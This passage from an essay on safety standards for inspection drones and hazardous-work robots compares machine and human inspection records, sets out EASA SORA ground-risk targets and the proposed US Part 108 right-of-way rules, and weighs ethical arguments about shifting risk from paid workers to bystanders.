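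The lack of rotation matters for machines as well. Suppose each inspection has an even chance of missing a certain kind of crack. If the inspections are independent, the chance that five in a row miss it is 1 in 32. Now suppose a drone's software misses the same half of these cracks every time. Its miss rate on any one inspection is the same, but after five inspections it will still have missed half the cracks, sixteen times as many as the independent inspectors. People are not fully independent either. FHWA found that inspectors who noticed fewer defects than average on one bridge tended to do so on others. But an agency can assign a different inspector next time, whereas a state that uses the same software on all its bridges repeats the same mistakes on all of them. Matching human inspectors on a single inspection therefore does not show that a drone will match them over the life of a bridge.

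### What drones can detect, and what the rules allow

To apply the human-level standard to a drone, a regulator needs its miss rate and false-alarm rate. *Development of an Integrated Unmanned Aerial System (UAS) Validation Center* (Connor and Capa Salinas, 2025) reports that drones' ability to detect defects was unknown, that there were no standard tests of whether a drone can inspect a bridge, and that agencies had to rely on what vendors and consultants told them.

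The closest cited evidence to a direct comparison is a 2019 trial at Purdue University in which inspectors examined steel bridge members either by hand or with a drone's help. Performance varied about as much with one method as with the other, which suggests that much depends on the inspector in both cases. This similarity doesn't show that the methods work equally well, because two groups can be equally inconsistent while one finds many more cracks.

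Connor and Capa Salinas designed tests to fill the gap. In the main one, a pilot standing outside a 40-foot cargo container flies a drone through it, past mock bridge parts and defective pieces of steel and concrete. The container blocks satellite navigation, as the underside of a bridge often does. Other tests expose the drone to wind, heat and cold. Connor and Capa Salinas took 10 to 12 inches as a safe clearance between a drone and the surfaces around it, which is about as close as the successful inspectors in the 2001 trial got to the welds. So distance alone doesn't necessarily put a small drone at a disadvantage, at least in still air.

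A certificate from such a test would show that a drone and its pilot can find known defects under controlled conditions. Establishing parity would also require testing human inspectors on the same defects. The same is true of crawlers (robots that move along the steel) and of software that marks cracks in photographs. A vendor's claim that its software finds 95 per cent of cracks means little without the size of the cracks, the number of false alarms and the score of a person who inspected the same steel.

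Meanwhile, drones are spreading for other reasons. FHWA's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, a factsheet promoting them, cites fewer lane closures, less need to send workers to dangerous places, and savings that some states put above 50 per cent. These are real benefits to workers and taxpayers, but they are not evidence that a bridge is sound.

US rules let drones replace people in some inspections but not in others. FHWA's *Questions and Answers on the National Bridge Inspection Standards* (2023) lists drones, along with ladders, cranes and rigging, as equipment that inspectors may use in a routine inspection, provided the inspectors can see every part well enough to judge its defects. The requirement is stricter for *non-redundant steel tension members*, which are parts whose failure could bring down a bridge, such as the tie girders at Memphis. An inspector must come within arm's length of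 the entire member, so a drone can assist but not replace the inspector. Where a hollow girder is too small to crawl through, inspectors should use mirrors, borescopes or other remote devices.

FHWA applies a similar rule to underwater inspections. Sonar may replace a diver for the general check known as Level I, but a diver still has to do the more detailed Level II work, because sonar has not been shown to reveal some of the smaller defects. If diving is too dangerous on the planned date, the agency should weigh the risks and send the diver later, when it is safe. FHWA thus considers the diver's safety when it allows sonar or a delay, but it does not accept a less thorough inspection to protect the diver.

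The arm's-length rule specifies how close the inspector must be but sets no minimum for how many cracks he must find. An inspector could satisfy it while missing every crack, and a drone that found twice as many cracks as people do would still fail. At Memphis, the annual inspections missed a fracture that a passing drone had filmed. But by 2019 that fracture was large enough to photograph from the river, and FHWA requires close inspection to find cracks while they are still small. The 2001 results support inspecting from close up, but they give much less reason to think that a person at arm's length will notice the cracks.

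### The argument for parity

The case for approving a machine that matches the human record, group by group, has four premises:

1. If the machine does not do the job, a human crew will.
2. The public already tolerates the risk that the crew poses to other people.
3. A death is equally bad whether a person's mistake or a machine's caused it.
4. The machine poses no more risk to any group than the crew does, and it takes the crew out of danger.

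Approving the machine therefore leaves no group worse off and makes the workers safer, so the regulator should approve it. If the machine matches the crew only in total, this conclusion also requires the premise that the workers' gain may make up for someone else's loss.

The assumption that a crew would otherwise do the job is true of the girders at Memphis, where the rules require a person. It is also true of routine inspections, but those inspectors often work from the deck or the ground, where they are in much less danger. A drone may easily see more than someone looking up from a riverbank, and its benefit would then be mainly in finding more defects. A drone that only matched the human record would have little advantage except its price.

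The claim about toleration is weaker than it looks, because toleration in HSE's sense depends on trust that someone is controlling the risk. Drivers who crossed the Memphis bridge presumably assumed that a yearly inspection would find a crack visible from a kayak. They put up with a lower risk than the one they actually faced, so their behaviour is poor evidence that they would have accepted the actual record had they known it.

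Some people also deny that deaths caused by machines and by human error should count equally. Their reasons appear in the arguments for holding machines to a stricter standard. The premise about the machine's own risk has to be checked by measurement, and those measurements are missing for bridge drones.

Critics of parity object that matching the human record is too low a standard when that record is poor. If inspectors report 4 per cent of the crack-like marks on a bridge, a drone that reports 5 per cent beats them, but no sensible bridge owner would be satisfied with it. Some respondents to the British government made a similar complaint about self-driving cars. They said "careful and competent" was not a high standard even for people and was unambitious for vehicles that can do better.

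Defenders of parity can reply that it is a minimum for deployment, not a target. If the regulator rejects the drone that reports 5 per cent, an inspector goes back on the lift and drivers get the human inspection that reports 4 per cent. The regulator can instead approve the drone and then require improvements, much as ALARP requires further precautions after a risk has fallen below the upper limit. The British government argues similarly that a standard higher than "careful and competent" would delay self-driving vehicles and the safety gains it expects from them.

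This reply works when the only alternatives are the drone and the inspectors as they are. Bridge inspection usually offers a third option, which is to improve the human inspection. FHWA recommended better training and clearer search procedures in 2001. After Memphis, Arkansas began to require a professional engineer on site for inspections of major bridges, and in December 2021 FHWA ordered states to use ultrasonic testing on bridges with similar weaknesses. Ultrasound can reveal cracks beneath the surface, which an ordinary camera cannot. It can also miss them, as a 1982 test of the weld that later failed at Memphis missed two large cracks, possibly because the operators scanned too small an area. Still, the fair comparison for a drone on such a bridge today is with an engineer on site and an ultrasonic test, not with the inspectors who missed the fracture.

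A regulator who treats parity as a minimum therefore has to keep the human record up to date. Otherwise, a drone approved in 2035 could be compared with inspectors from 2001 instead of those working at the time. Updating the record will become harder as drones take over, because fewer people will be doing the inspections that set the standard.

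## Counting only bystanders: the rule for uncrewed aircraft

Aviation authorities consider whether a drone could kill someone by falling on them or by hitting another aircraft. They leave the quality of its work to others, so a bridge inspection drone that misses 30 per cent of the cracks may still get permission to fly. In Europe, their numerical target also excludes the drone's crew, which makes it the clearest example of a bystander-only standard in use.

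European authorities use a method called the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities, wrote it with help from drone companies such as Wing, DJI and Zipline, and released edition 2.5 as *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024). The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, adopted that edition in September 2025. SORA is for flights that are risky enough to need permission but not risky enough for the drone to need certification like an airliner. A flight along a power line, out of the pilot's sight, would normally qualify.

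### A human-level ceiling for bystanders

EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) sets a target level of safety of fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours. For collisions with crewed aircraft, the target is fewer than one per 10 million flight hours where pilots avoid each other mainly by sight, and fewer than one per billion flight hours where air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart.

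The two collision rates differ by a factor of 100, but the death rates they imply are much closer. If a collision with a light aircraft kills both people on board, one collision per 10 million hours comes to 0.2 deaths per million hours. If a collision with an airliner kills 150 people, one collision per billion hours comes to 0.15 deaths per million hours. The pilots and passengers of these aircraft count as bystanders, as pedestrians do.

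SORA counts only the risk to bystanders. EASA explains that the figures keep this risk no higher than the risk crewed aviation poses to them, a level it regards as socially acceptable.

EASA refers to two JARUS papers for the derivation of the ground figure. *Safety Risk Assessment of Unmanned Aircraft System Operations for Urban Air Mobility* (Jiang, 2023) describes a separate calculation by Melnyk and colleagues that shows how such a comparison works. They used accident statistics to find how often crewed aircraft kill people on the ground, then calculated the failure rate at which a drone would kill people on the ground no more often. For flights over cities, that rate ranged from about one failure per 2,900 hours for a drone of up to 2 kg to one per 50 million hours for a drone of more than 4,550 kg.

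It is doubtful whether the public ever accepted the crewed figure. Jiang points out that almost everyone who dies in commercial aviation is on board, so deaths on the ground per flight hour have had little influence on its regulation. Airlines prevent crashes mainly to protect the people on board, which also protects the people below. Those on the ground, like the drivers at Memphis, may tolerate a risk they have never thought about.

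Crewed aviation is also often the wrong baseline for hazardous work. The comparison is fair if a drone replaces a helicopter that patrolled a power line. But an inspector who walked beneath the line posed almost no risk to passers-by. A drone that replaces her and only just meets the target exposes passers-by to a new risk, so it would fail a group-by-group comparison with her.

### From crashes to deaths

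The ground target becomes a limit on crashes through a simple formula:

deaths per flight hour = crashes per flight hour × people per square metre × area struck, in square metres.

Suppose a drone flies over a district with 100 people per square kilometre, or 0.0001 per square metre, and a crash strikes 10 square metres. Each crash then kills 0.0001 × 10 = 0.001 people on average. One crash per 1,000 hours gives one death per million hours, which is the ceiling. Over a city with 10,000 people per square kilometre, each crash kills 0.1 people on average, so the drone can crash at most once per 100,000 hours to stay within the ceiling.

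This version of the formula assumes that everyone in the area struck is outdoors and dies. The area can be much larger than the drone, because a falling aircraft may glide and then slide along the ground. EASA's *Specific operation risk assessment* (2023), a set of training slides, calculates an area of 120 square metres for a 23 kg drone with a wingspan of 3.3 metres. According to the slides, an impact of more than about 80 joules, roughly the energy of a 1 kg object dropped from 8 metres, can kill, so above that level the most important factor is the drone's size rather than its weight.

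| People per square kilometre | Hours per crash needed, 10 m² struck | Hours per crash needed, 120 m² struck |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 12,000 |
| 3,000 | 30,000 | 360,000 |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,200,000 |

Operators normally look up a ground risk class in a table, such as CAA Norway's *Select intrinsic Ground Risk Class*, instead of doing this calculation. A drone up to a metre across with a top speed of 25 metres per second is in class 4 where there are fewer than 500 people per square kilometre, and in class 5 where there are fewer than 5,000. Each tenfold increase in density adds one class. The ground class and a similar class for air traffic together determine how much evidence the operator must produce about the drone's design, maintenance and crew training. Proving the very low crash rates in the table's last column is a separate problem.

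An operator can meet the target by using a more reliable drone or by keeping the drone away from people. In its slides, EASA suggests flying at night, when most people are at home, and crossing streets at right angles instead of following them. A parachute also helps by softening the impact. If a fire brigade clears the streets, cutting the density from 10,000 to 100 people per square kilometre, it can use a drone that crashes a hundred times as often and still meet the target. Clearing the area is often realistic in hazardous work, because the danger that makes a robot useful is also a reason to evacuate.

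### Who counts as involved

The formula counts only uninvolved people, so the result can depend on how the operator classifies the people below. Suppose 40 people are working on an industrial site of 0.4 square kilometres, a density of 100 people per square kilometre. If the operator classifies them all as uninvolved, a drone that would hit an area of 10 square metres in a crash may crash at most once per 1,000 hours. If the operator classifies them all as involved, the density of uninvolved people is zero, and the formula sets no limit on crashes over the site.

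EASA tries to prevent abuse of this exclusion by requiring more than presence on the site. Involved people should give informed consent and explicitly agree to take part in the operation, and the operator should still protect them with suitable procedures. But EASA sets no numerical limit on the risk to them. A company that gets its staff to sign a form before each flight could lower its assessed ground risk without making anyone safer.

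Defenders of the narrow scope can answer that workplace law also protects workers. In Britain, HSE's limits and the ALARP duty cover the same 40 people, whether or not they have signed anything. An aviation authority that also set limits for the drone's crew might duplicate the work of the safety inspector, who knows the site better. This is a good answer where the workplace regulator is active, but a weaker one where workplace law offers little protection or where the people on the site are volunteers whom it may not cover.

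The categories are harder to apply at an emergency. A firefighter working on a roof when her commander launches a drone probably knows about it, but she may never have explicitly agreed to take part. A resident trapped on the third floor has not agreed. The resident is a bystander if the drone falls on her, but she is also a person served, because the crew may find her only through its camera. SORA's target covers the risk that the drone hits her, but not the risk that it fails to help the crew find her.

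A design for a search-and-rescue swarm shows how large the difference can be. *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (2026) uses severity classes aligned with SORA for a search in a sparsely populated area. It classes the uncontrolled crash of one drone as "hazardous", with a target of less than one per 10 million hours, and a failure to detect the missing person as "minor", with a target of less than one per 1,000 hours. The crash target is strict because a drone that has lost control may stray into the path of other aircraft. A system that met both targets exactly would fail to detect the missing person 10,000 times for every uncontrolled crash, although a missed detection is the failure more likely to kill someone who is lying injured.

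### Many flights over the same people

A limit on risk per flight hour does not cap how many hours drones may fly. Jiang, Blom and Sharpanskykh (2020), in *Third Party Risk Indicators and Their Use in Safety Regulations*, examined European and American methods and found that none accounted for how risk accumulates when many flights pass over the same population each year. The version of SORA they examined, 2.0, still assessed ground risk qualitatively. Edition 2.5 made the assessment quantitative, but its target is still a rate per flight hour, so the criticism still applies.

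Jiang and colleagues calculate the yearly risk to someone who always stays in one place from the chance that every flight misses her. If each of *N* flights has the same small probability *r* of killing her, then

yearly risk = 1 − (1 − *r*)^*N* ≈ *N* × *r*.

The risk therefore grows almost in proportion to the number of flights. Suppose that drones only just meet the ground target and spend all their time over the same 5,000 people, who share the risk equally. After 5,000 flight hours in a year, the expected deaths are 0.005, and each resident's risk is 1 in a million. Jiang and colleagues give that figure as the Dutch limit for populated areas around airports and hazardous installations. A single drone would reach that limit by flying just under 14 hours a day. Even with every flight meeting the target, a hundred drones flying those hours would kill someone every two years on average and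 expose each resident to a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, which is HSE's limit for the public.

This hardly matters for bridges, because a drone that spends five hours a year at one bridge adds very little to anybody's risk. Drones that patrol a refinery all day, or take off from the same fire station for every alarm, are closer to the example.

One could reply that the authority that approves a flight shouldn't have to deal with accumulation. The Netherlands limits the yearly risk around an airport through land-use decisions, and could treat drones the same way. Jiang tested yearly measures of this kind on an imaginary parcel-delivery service in Delft. He argues that they would bring drones into line with the rules for airports and hazardous plants, although he also found considerable uncertainty in the models. Such a limit would have the same problem as HSE's limit for a single plant, because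 several companies may fly over the same roofs, each with its own authorisation. Somebody would have to add up their hours and decide which company must stop when the total gets too high.

Another reply is that more flights also do more good. If every flight hour finds the same number of gas leaks, a fixed number of deaths per hour keeps the ratio of harm to benefit constant. That justifies the total number of deaths, but the 5,000 residents don't benefit if the leaks are somewhere else.

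### Damage to things that people depend on

EASA leaves damage to critical infrastructure out of SORA because countries differ in how sensitive they are to it and the risk is hard to quantify. It recommends a separate assessment with the organisation that runs the infrastructure, because that organisation knows the threats best.

For inspection drones this is a large omission, since they spend their working lives next to infrastructure. Take a drone at a chemical plant that crashes once per 1,000 hours. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1 crash in 1,000 ruptures a tank and that the resulting explosion kills 50 people outside the fence. The expected deaths are

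1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 50 = 0.00005 per flight hour,

or 50 per million hours. That is fifty times the ground target, yet none of these deaths appear in the formula, which includes only people whom the drone itself strikes.

Jiang and colleagues class infrastructure under inspection as a "second party", meaning that it benefits from the flight, and an electricity company can reasonably accept a small risk to its own cable in return for a cheaper inspection. But a patient whose ventilator depends on that cable for power hasn't consented to the risk. A separate assessment can protect her only if someone carries it out and has the power to stop the flight. Even then, the authority might approve a flight that is just below the limit in both assessments, although the combined risk would be too high.

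SORA also leaves out some deaths that a drone causes more directly. Jiang and colleagues found that edition 2.0 did not count people on the ground killed by wreckage from a mid-air collision. EASA has postponed addressing the risk of collisions between two drones until a future edition. This risk will matter more as the number of drones grows.

### Complaints that the rules are too strict

Drone operators have the opposite complaint. SORA requires *containment*, which means keeping an out-of-control drone out of more crowded areas nearby. DCRO, a Dutch association of drone operators, considers the current requirements disproportionate. According to Unmanned Airspace's *Dutch RPAS association finds flyaway risk is significantly less than previously accepted*, DCRO put the chance of a flyaway at about one per million flight hours, compared with one per 10,000 in JARUS's guidelines. If DCRO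 is right, the guidelines overstate the chance of a flyaway a hundredfold.

The evidence for the lower figure is weak. DCRO's *Probability of UAS Flyaway* (2025) concedes that the available statistics are not specific enough, or are biased because operators and manufacturers have an interest in a low number. Data from the manufacturer DJI, including figures from 5.4 million flights of one model, supported DCRO's result. If those flights averaged 20 minutes, they would total 1.8 million hours, and at DCRO's rate only about two flyaways would be expected in that time, so a few unreported cases would change the result substantially. DCRO sensibly asks authorities to make the collection of safety statistics compulsory and uniform, but it also asks them to stop considering the ground risk in neighbouring areas for professional operators. It would be more prudent to collect the statistics before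 making that change.

Another complaint is that some thresholds for drones are stricter than those for crewed aircraft, although the declared aim is parity. Jiang and colleagues note that JARUS's guidance for certified drones, the category above SORA, classes a failure that could kill even one person as "catastrophic". The standards for conventional aircraft class the death of one occupant as "hazardous" and reserve "catastrophic" for several deaths. For the largest aircraft, a catastrophic failure must occur less than once per billion flight hours and a hazardous one less than once per 10 million, so a failure that kills one person must be a hundred times rarer on a large drone than on a crewed aircraft of the same type.

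One could defend this difference on two grounds. An occupant chose to board the aircraft, whereas anyone a drone kills is probably a bystander. A pilot can also try to steer a failing aircraft away from houses, so drones might still cause more deaths on the ground at the same failure rate. These are reasons to protect bystanders well, but if the authorities use them to justify a stricter threshold than the one for crewed aviation, they should not call it parity.

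### Right of way under the American proposal

In the United States, most commercial drone pilots must keep the aircraft in sight unless the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grants them a waiver. A proposed rule, Part 108, would allow routine flights out of the pilot's sight. The FAA published the proposal in August 2025 and has until 7 December 2026 to issue the final version. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that a White House office had been reviewing the final version since July and was still reviewing it on 3 December.

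The proposal would change the right-of-way rules so that, under certain conditions, a crewed aircraft that doesn't broadcast its position electronically would have to yield to a Part 108 drone. Ryan lists exceptions for aircraft arriving at or leaving airports and heliports, for Class B and Class C controlled airspace, and for the most densely populated areas.

CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight*, an analysis by two researchers at a Washington think tank, explains that the FAA would require drones in Class B and C airspace and over the most densely populated areas to detect other aircraft whether or not they broadcast their position. Elsewhere, drones would need to detect only aircraft that broadcast, so they would not have to detect every aircraft that must yield to them.

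These provisions matter for inspections because the proposal would let drones fly within 50 feet of a structure, and power lines and pipelines often run through open country, where the exceptions would seldom apply. For example, a crop-spraying plane without a transmitter might cross a rural power line while a drone is inspecting it. The pilot would have to yield, but she may not notice a small drone against the fields, and the drone may be unable to detect her plane. A right-of-way rule settles who is at fault after a collision, but it prevents one only if the party that must yield can see the other.

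In Europe, by contrast, SORA classes the crop-sprayer's pilot as a bystander, and the drone's operator has to show that he can keep the risk to her low enough. EASA's slides treat flights close beside a tall obstacle as having a negligible chance of meeting a crewed aircraft, so both approaches benefit from how few pilots fly that low. But in the European method this assumption lowers the estimated risk without making the pilot responsible for avoiding the drone.

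The American dispute is about who can prevent a collision at a reasonable cost. CSIS reports that some drone manufacturers consider even the limited detection requirement an unrealistic technical burden and would prefer more crewed aircraft to carry transmitters. An aircraft owner can choose to fit a transmitter, which makes the aircraft visible to every suitably equipped drone nearby, but a pedestrian can do little about a drone overhead. Delay can also do harm. After Hurricane Helene in 2024, the line-of-sight rule restricted drone flights that could have surveyed long stretches of flooded road or carried supplies to cut-off communities.

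Organisations representing private and small commercial aircraft answer that many older planes cannot reasonably be expected to carry the equipment, and that newcomers to the airspace should be responsible for avoiding collisions. Daleo (2026) reports in *The Great Drone Debate* that some drone companies also criticise the proposal, and that critics doubt the FAA can enforce rules for so many flights. The FAA reopened the right-of-way provisions for comment in January 2026.

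The most important criticism seems to be CSIS's, that the proposal uses population density to measure the wrong risk. Density is a good guide to how many people a falling drone might hit, as in SORA's formula, but a poor guide to how many aircraft are nearby. Low-flying aircraft can be common over farmland and rare over some towns. The proposal would therefore require drones to detect aircraft that don't broadcast their position in some places where there are few, but not in others where there are many. CSIS recommends requiring detection wherever there is a meaningful chance of meeting such an aircraft, and encouraging more aircraft to broadcast. That would make some power-line drones more expensive, but the crop-sprayer's pilot would no longer be the only one responsible for avoiding a collision with a drone she may be unable to see.

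## Moving risk from willing workers to other people

The crop-sprayer's pilot takes on a new risk so that power-line workers can stay off the pylons. Nobody asked her, and she gets nothing for it, while the workers applied for their jobs, trained for them and draw a wage. Because of this difference, many people would object to offsetting one death among the public with one life saved among the workers, as HSE's method does. Their argument has four premises:

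1. Workers have accepted the risks of their job, and their employer pays them for it.
2. Bystanders have not accepted the machine's risk, and nobody pays them.
3. Imposing a risk on someone needs a stronger justification than letting her run one she has accepted for pay.
4. A machine that replaces a crew removes an accepted risk and adds an imposed one.

So saving a worker's life does not by itself justify the loss of a bystander's.

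This rules out an exchange of one for one but doesn't set any other rate. Let *w* be the number of workers' lives it takes to justify one bystander's death. In the ledger for 100,000 jobs, the robot saves 20 workers and kills four more bystanders than the crew did, so it is justified if

20 ≥ 4 × *w*,

which means that *w* can be at most 5. A regulator who sets *w* at 3 can accept all four premises and still approve the robot, while one who sets it at 10 has to reject it.

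### Starr's factor of a thousand

In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr, in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, tried to measure the difference in how the public treats chosen and unchosen risks. He compared deaths per hour of exposure with benefits in dollars. He estimated that, for similar benefits, people accept about a thousand times more risk from activities they choose, such as skiing and hunting, than from things they can't avoid, such as the electricity supply. He assumed that society had found acceptable balances of risk and benefit by trial and error, and that accident statistics therefore show how much risk people will accept.

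Starr's figure of 1,000 doesn't measure *w*. Someone who skis but objects to a power station next door accepts more risk from her own choices than from her neighbours', but she needn't believe that a skier's death matters a thousand times less than a neighbour's. If *w* were 1,000, saving 20 workers would justify only 0.02 extra bystander deaths per 100,000 jobs, and hardly any robot could work near the public.

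The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and their colleagues challenged Starr's assumption in 1978. They asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, to rate the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies and to say how safe each should be. The respondents thought most of the current risks were too high, so the accident record was a poor guide to what they accepted. They did want stricter standards for involuntary risks, but they also tended to see those risks as new and poorly understood, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference was due to consent. When researchers repeated the survey almost 40 years later, the ranking of the risks had barely changed.

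Neither method can settle the moral question of which risks deserve more protection, because people may be wrong about it. But the 1978 results suggest that the public will be wary of a robot for several reasons. Some of that wariness may fade as people get used to the robot, but familiarity alone won't mean they have consented to the risk.

### Pressure, duty and benefit

Workers accept their risks more freely in some jobs than in others. A firefighter in a rich city can probably find other work, but a deminer in a poor farming district may have no other way to earn a wage. In that case, his agreement shows only that he prefers the job to having no wage. The same problem arises in radiation protection, where the limits allow workers higher doses than the public. The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority's *Ethical Problems in Radiation Protection* recommends more caution about such lenient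 limits.

Pay for risk is also uneven. If preventing a death is valued at about £2 million, a firefighter who faces a 1 in 2,000 risk of death each year should get about £1,000 a year extra. Some do, but most American firefighters are volunteers and accept the risk without pay.

Economic pressure weakens the argument against the robot. If workers never had a real choice, their risk is imposed too, and *w* moves towards 1. Free consent may mean that an employer didn't wrong a worker by sending her in, but it doesn't make her death less bad for her or her family. Her consent also presumably covers only the risks the job requires. Once a robot can clear the burning warehouse, a firefighter who signed up ten years ago can reasonably say that she never agreed to be crushed doing something a machine could do.

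Professional duty is a better reason to treat workers and bystanders differently. Firefighters promise to take risks for the public, and a firefighter who pushed a wall onto pedestrians to protect herself would be failing at her job. But the duty depends on what is at stake. It may require her to enter a building where someone is trapped, but it hardly requires her to die for the fabric in an unoccupied warehouse. When the duty doesn't require her to go in, a regulator can't cite it as a reason to reject the robot and send her instead.

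Some bystanders benefit from the work. Suppose the robot kills five neighbours but prevents eight deaths in the same group, because it enters buildings that a crew would have abandoned and stops fires from spreading. The neighbours' overall risk falls, and the robot's danger is more like the side effect of a medicine than pollution from a factory. But the benefit has to reach the people at risk, as with the drones that look for gas leaks.

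The idea that every life counts equally seems to be a reason to reject the third premise. If a firefighter's life is worth as much as a pedestrian's, 20 firefighters saved are worth more than four pedestrians lost. Defenders of the premise can agree that the lives are worth the same and still deny that this settles what anyone may do to save them. Most people think a surgeon may not kill one patient and use his organs to save five others, although they don't think his life is worth more than theirs. The robot's case is less clear, because the fire department doesn't intend anyone's death and is responsible for the risk to firefighters as well as the risk to pedestrians. If firefighters die because the department sent them under a weak roof, it can hardly claim that it merely let them die.

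### Adding up the deaths

Cost-benefit analysis sets *w* at 1. *Risk Within Reason* (Zeckhauser and Viscusi, 1990) argues that society overreacts to some risks and nearly ignores others. It overreacts to risks from action rather than inaction and to those of frontier technologies, and does too little about voluntary risks such as driving and diet. The risk of a robot killing a pedestrian would belong to both overrated groups, while a firefighter's death might be seen as part of the job. On this view, a regulator should set aside the greater alarm over the pedestrian's death and approve the robot because it reduces total deaths.

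Across 100,000 jobs, this policy would save lives, because luck mostly averages out over that many. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004) accepts that adding up expected deaths is a fairly safe way to minimise actual deaths when there are many decisions. But he objects that this method treats people as containers of harm and benefit, so that a loss to one person can always be made up for by a large enough gain to someone else.

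Hansson describes a gas leak in a chemical factory that only one repairman can fix. If he goes, he has a 0.9 chance of dying in an explosion. The alternative is to release the gas, which gives each of 10,000 people nearby a 0.001 chance of dying. The expected deaths are 0.9 if he goes and 10 if he doesn't. Hansson thinks a rational decision-maker might still refuse to send him, out of fairness to him. Releasing the gas would move risk from a worker to the public at a far worse rate than the robot does. Concern for individuals can therefore favour the worker over bystanders, as it does here because the repairman's risk is 900 times that of any neighbour.

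### A right not to be put at risk

Hansson starts from a right not to have other people's actions put one's health or property at risk. If this right were absolute, it would forbid driving, so he asks when other considerations may override it. He calls this the *exemption problem* and examines five possible rules.

His first rule permits a risk if a greater benefit to anyone outweighs it, which is cost-benefit analysis again. The second requires the greater benefit to go to the person at risk, and would prohibit nearly all driving, since most drivers do nothing for the people they endanger. The third also allows reciprocal risks, so I may expose you to the risk of my driving if you may expose me to the risk of yours. The fourth extends this to exchanges of different risks, provided the person exposed gains from the system as a whole. One person can then live near a factory whose products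 she doesn't use while someone else lives near the factory that supplies her.

The fourth rule would still allow a society in which one class of workers takes all the dangerous jobs and is barely better off than it would be outside society. Hansson's fifth and last rule, which he calls preliminary, therefore allows others to put a person at risk only within a fair system of sharing risks that benefits her.

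This rule distinguishes two cases that have the same total in the ledger. If the robots' risk is spread over 2 million people, the four additional deaths raise each person's yearly risk of death by 1 in 500,000. In return, everyone gets a fire service that may use the same robots at their own home, which looks like a fair exchange. If the risk falls only on the 5,000 people living near a few industrial districts, each person's yearly risk rises by 1 in 1,250. They might still gain overall from living in a city with a good fire service, but they would bear far more than their share of the danger.

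The rule also protects the firefighters. Human crews suffer 20 of the 21 deaths in the ledger, an unequal division of risk like the one in Hansson's society with two classes of workers. A regulator who counted only bystanders would overlook that unfairness. But Hansson doesn't say how to measure a fair share, so two regulators could apply his rule in good faith and still disagree about the robot.

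Hansson (2018) gives a later, more practical method in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*. He sorts the people concerned by whether they are exposed to the risk, benefit from it or decide about it, and then looks for troubling combinations of these roles. A fire captain who leads her crew inside both decides about the risk and is exposed to it. If she sends a robot instead, she still decides, but the risk falls on a pedestrian who has no say. Sending the robot can still be right, but the captain has one less reason to be cautious.

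### What each person could reject

Contractualism also rules out adding up the deaths. In philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. Endörfer (2025) explains in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* that people may object to a principle only because of its effect on a single person, not because of its combined effect on several people. Nobody may reasonably reject a principle if every alternative would burden someone else much more. So it would be wrong to kill one man to spare ten million people a slight discomfort, because none of them has a complaint as strong as his.

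Contractualists disagree about how to compare complaints about risk. *Ex ante* contractualists compare people's prospects before anyone knows who will be hurt, and discount each harm by its probability. *Ex post* contractualists compare the outcomes they expect, so if it is almost certain that someone will die, they treat that person's complaint as a complaint against death, even if each person's chance of dying is small.

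*On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) describes and then criticises a case that Johann Frick uses to defend the ex ante view. A virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves them all but paralyses one leg of each child. A second gives each child a 99.9 per cent chance of complete health and a 0.1 per cent chance of death, so about 1,000 will die. An ex post contractualist has to choose the first vaccine, because the children who die would have the strongest complaint. Frick asks what we would choose for one child if we cared only about her. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the first vaccine has an expected value of 8 for her and the second 9.99. The same is true of every child, so the second vaccine is in each child's interest, and we can tell the parents of those who die that we did the best we could for their child.

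This reply does not apply to many robots, because a robot may save firefighters and endanger neighbours, whereas the vaccine protects the same children who run its risk. In cases like the robot's, which Frick calls competitive, an ex ante contractualist has to compare the strongest complaint on each side. If regulators forbid the robot, each firefighter runs a yearly risk of 1 in 2,000. If they allow it and the risk falls on 2 million people, each person's risk rises by 1 in 500,000, so the firefighters' complaint is 250 times stronger. If the risk falls on the industrial districts instead, each neighbour's risk rises by 1 in 1,250, and the neighbours have the stronger complaint. Under the ex ante view, as under Hansson's rule, the robot is therefore acceptable in the first case but not in the second.

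The ex post view gives a less stable answer. Some firefighters will die if crews are used, and some bystanders will die if robots are used. Each victim loses a life, so each has an equally strong complaint, however many victims there are on either side. Scanlon lets numbers break such ties, which favours robots because fewer people die. But if a firefighter's choice of career weakens her complaint even slightly, there is no tie, and preventing one additional bystander death would take priority over saving any number of firefighters. It is hard to believe that such a slight difference in complaints could matter that much.

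The ex ante view has its own difficulty, because its answer can depend on whether we know who would die. Rüger imagines a villain with 26 hostages in glass boxes. He will either shoot the one in the weak box, who will die, or shoot at the other 25, whom broken glass will disfigure, reducing their well-being from 10 to 9.5. If we can see who is in the weak box, contractualists save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in it. Letting the villain kill that person gives each hostage an expected well-being of about 9.62, while saving her gives each about 9.52. The ex ante view therefore lets her die. Rüger sees no reason why making the boxes opaque should change whether we save her.

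An assessor could approve robots by not asking where they will work, which would let her treat their risk as spread across the city. If she looked at a map of the industrial districts, she would see that the risk is concentrated there and have to reject them. Frick allows decisions without full information when getting it would be too expensive, but that exception doesn't apply here because a map costs little.

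James (2012), in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, describes a dilemma between the two views, in which ex post objections would rule out most public policy, but it is unclear how a fully ex ante view differs from cost-benefit analysis. In the ledger, the ex ante view differs from cost-benefit analysis only when the risk is concentrated.

### Paying the people at risk

If the neighbours object that they bear a risk and get nothing for it, the operator could pay them. Morgan-Knapp (2015) argues in *Nonconsequentialist Precaution* that regulators should permit a beneficial but risky activity only if nobody can expect to be worse off because of it. Regulators can meet this condition by making the activity safer or by redirecting some of its benefits to the people who would otherwise lose. His rule resembles the human-level standard applied group by group, except that money can make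 up for risk.

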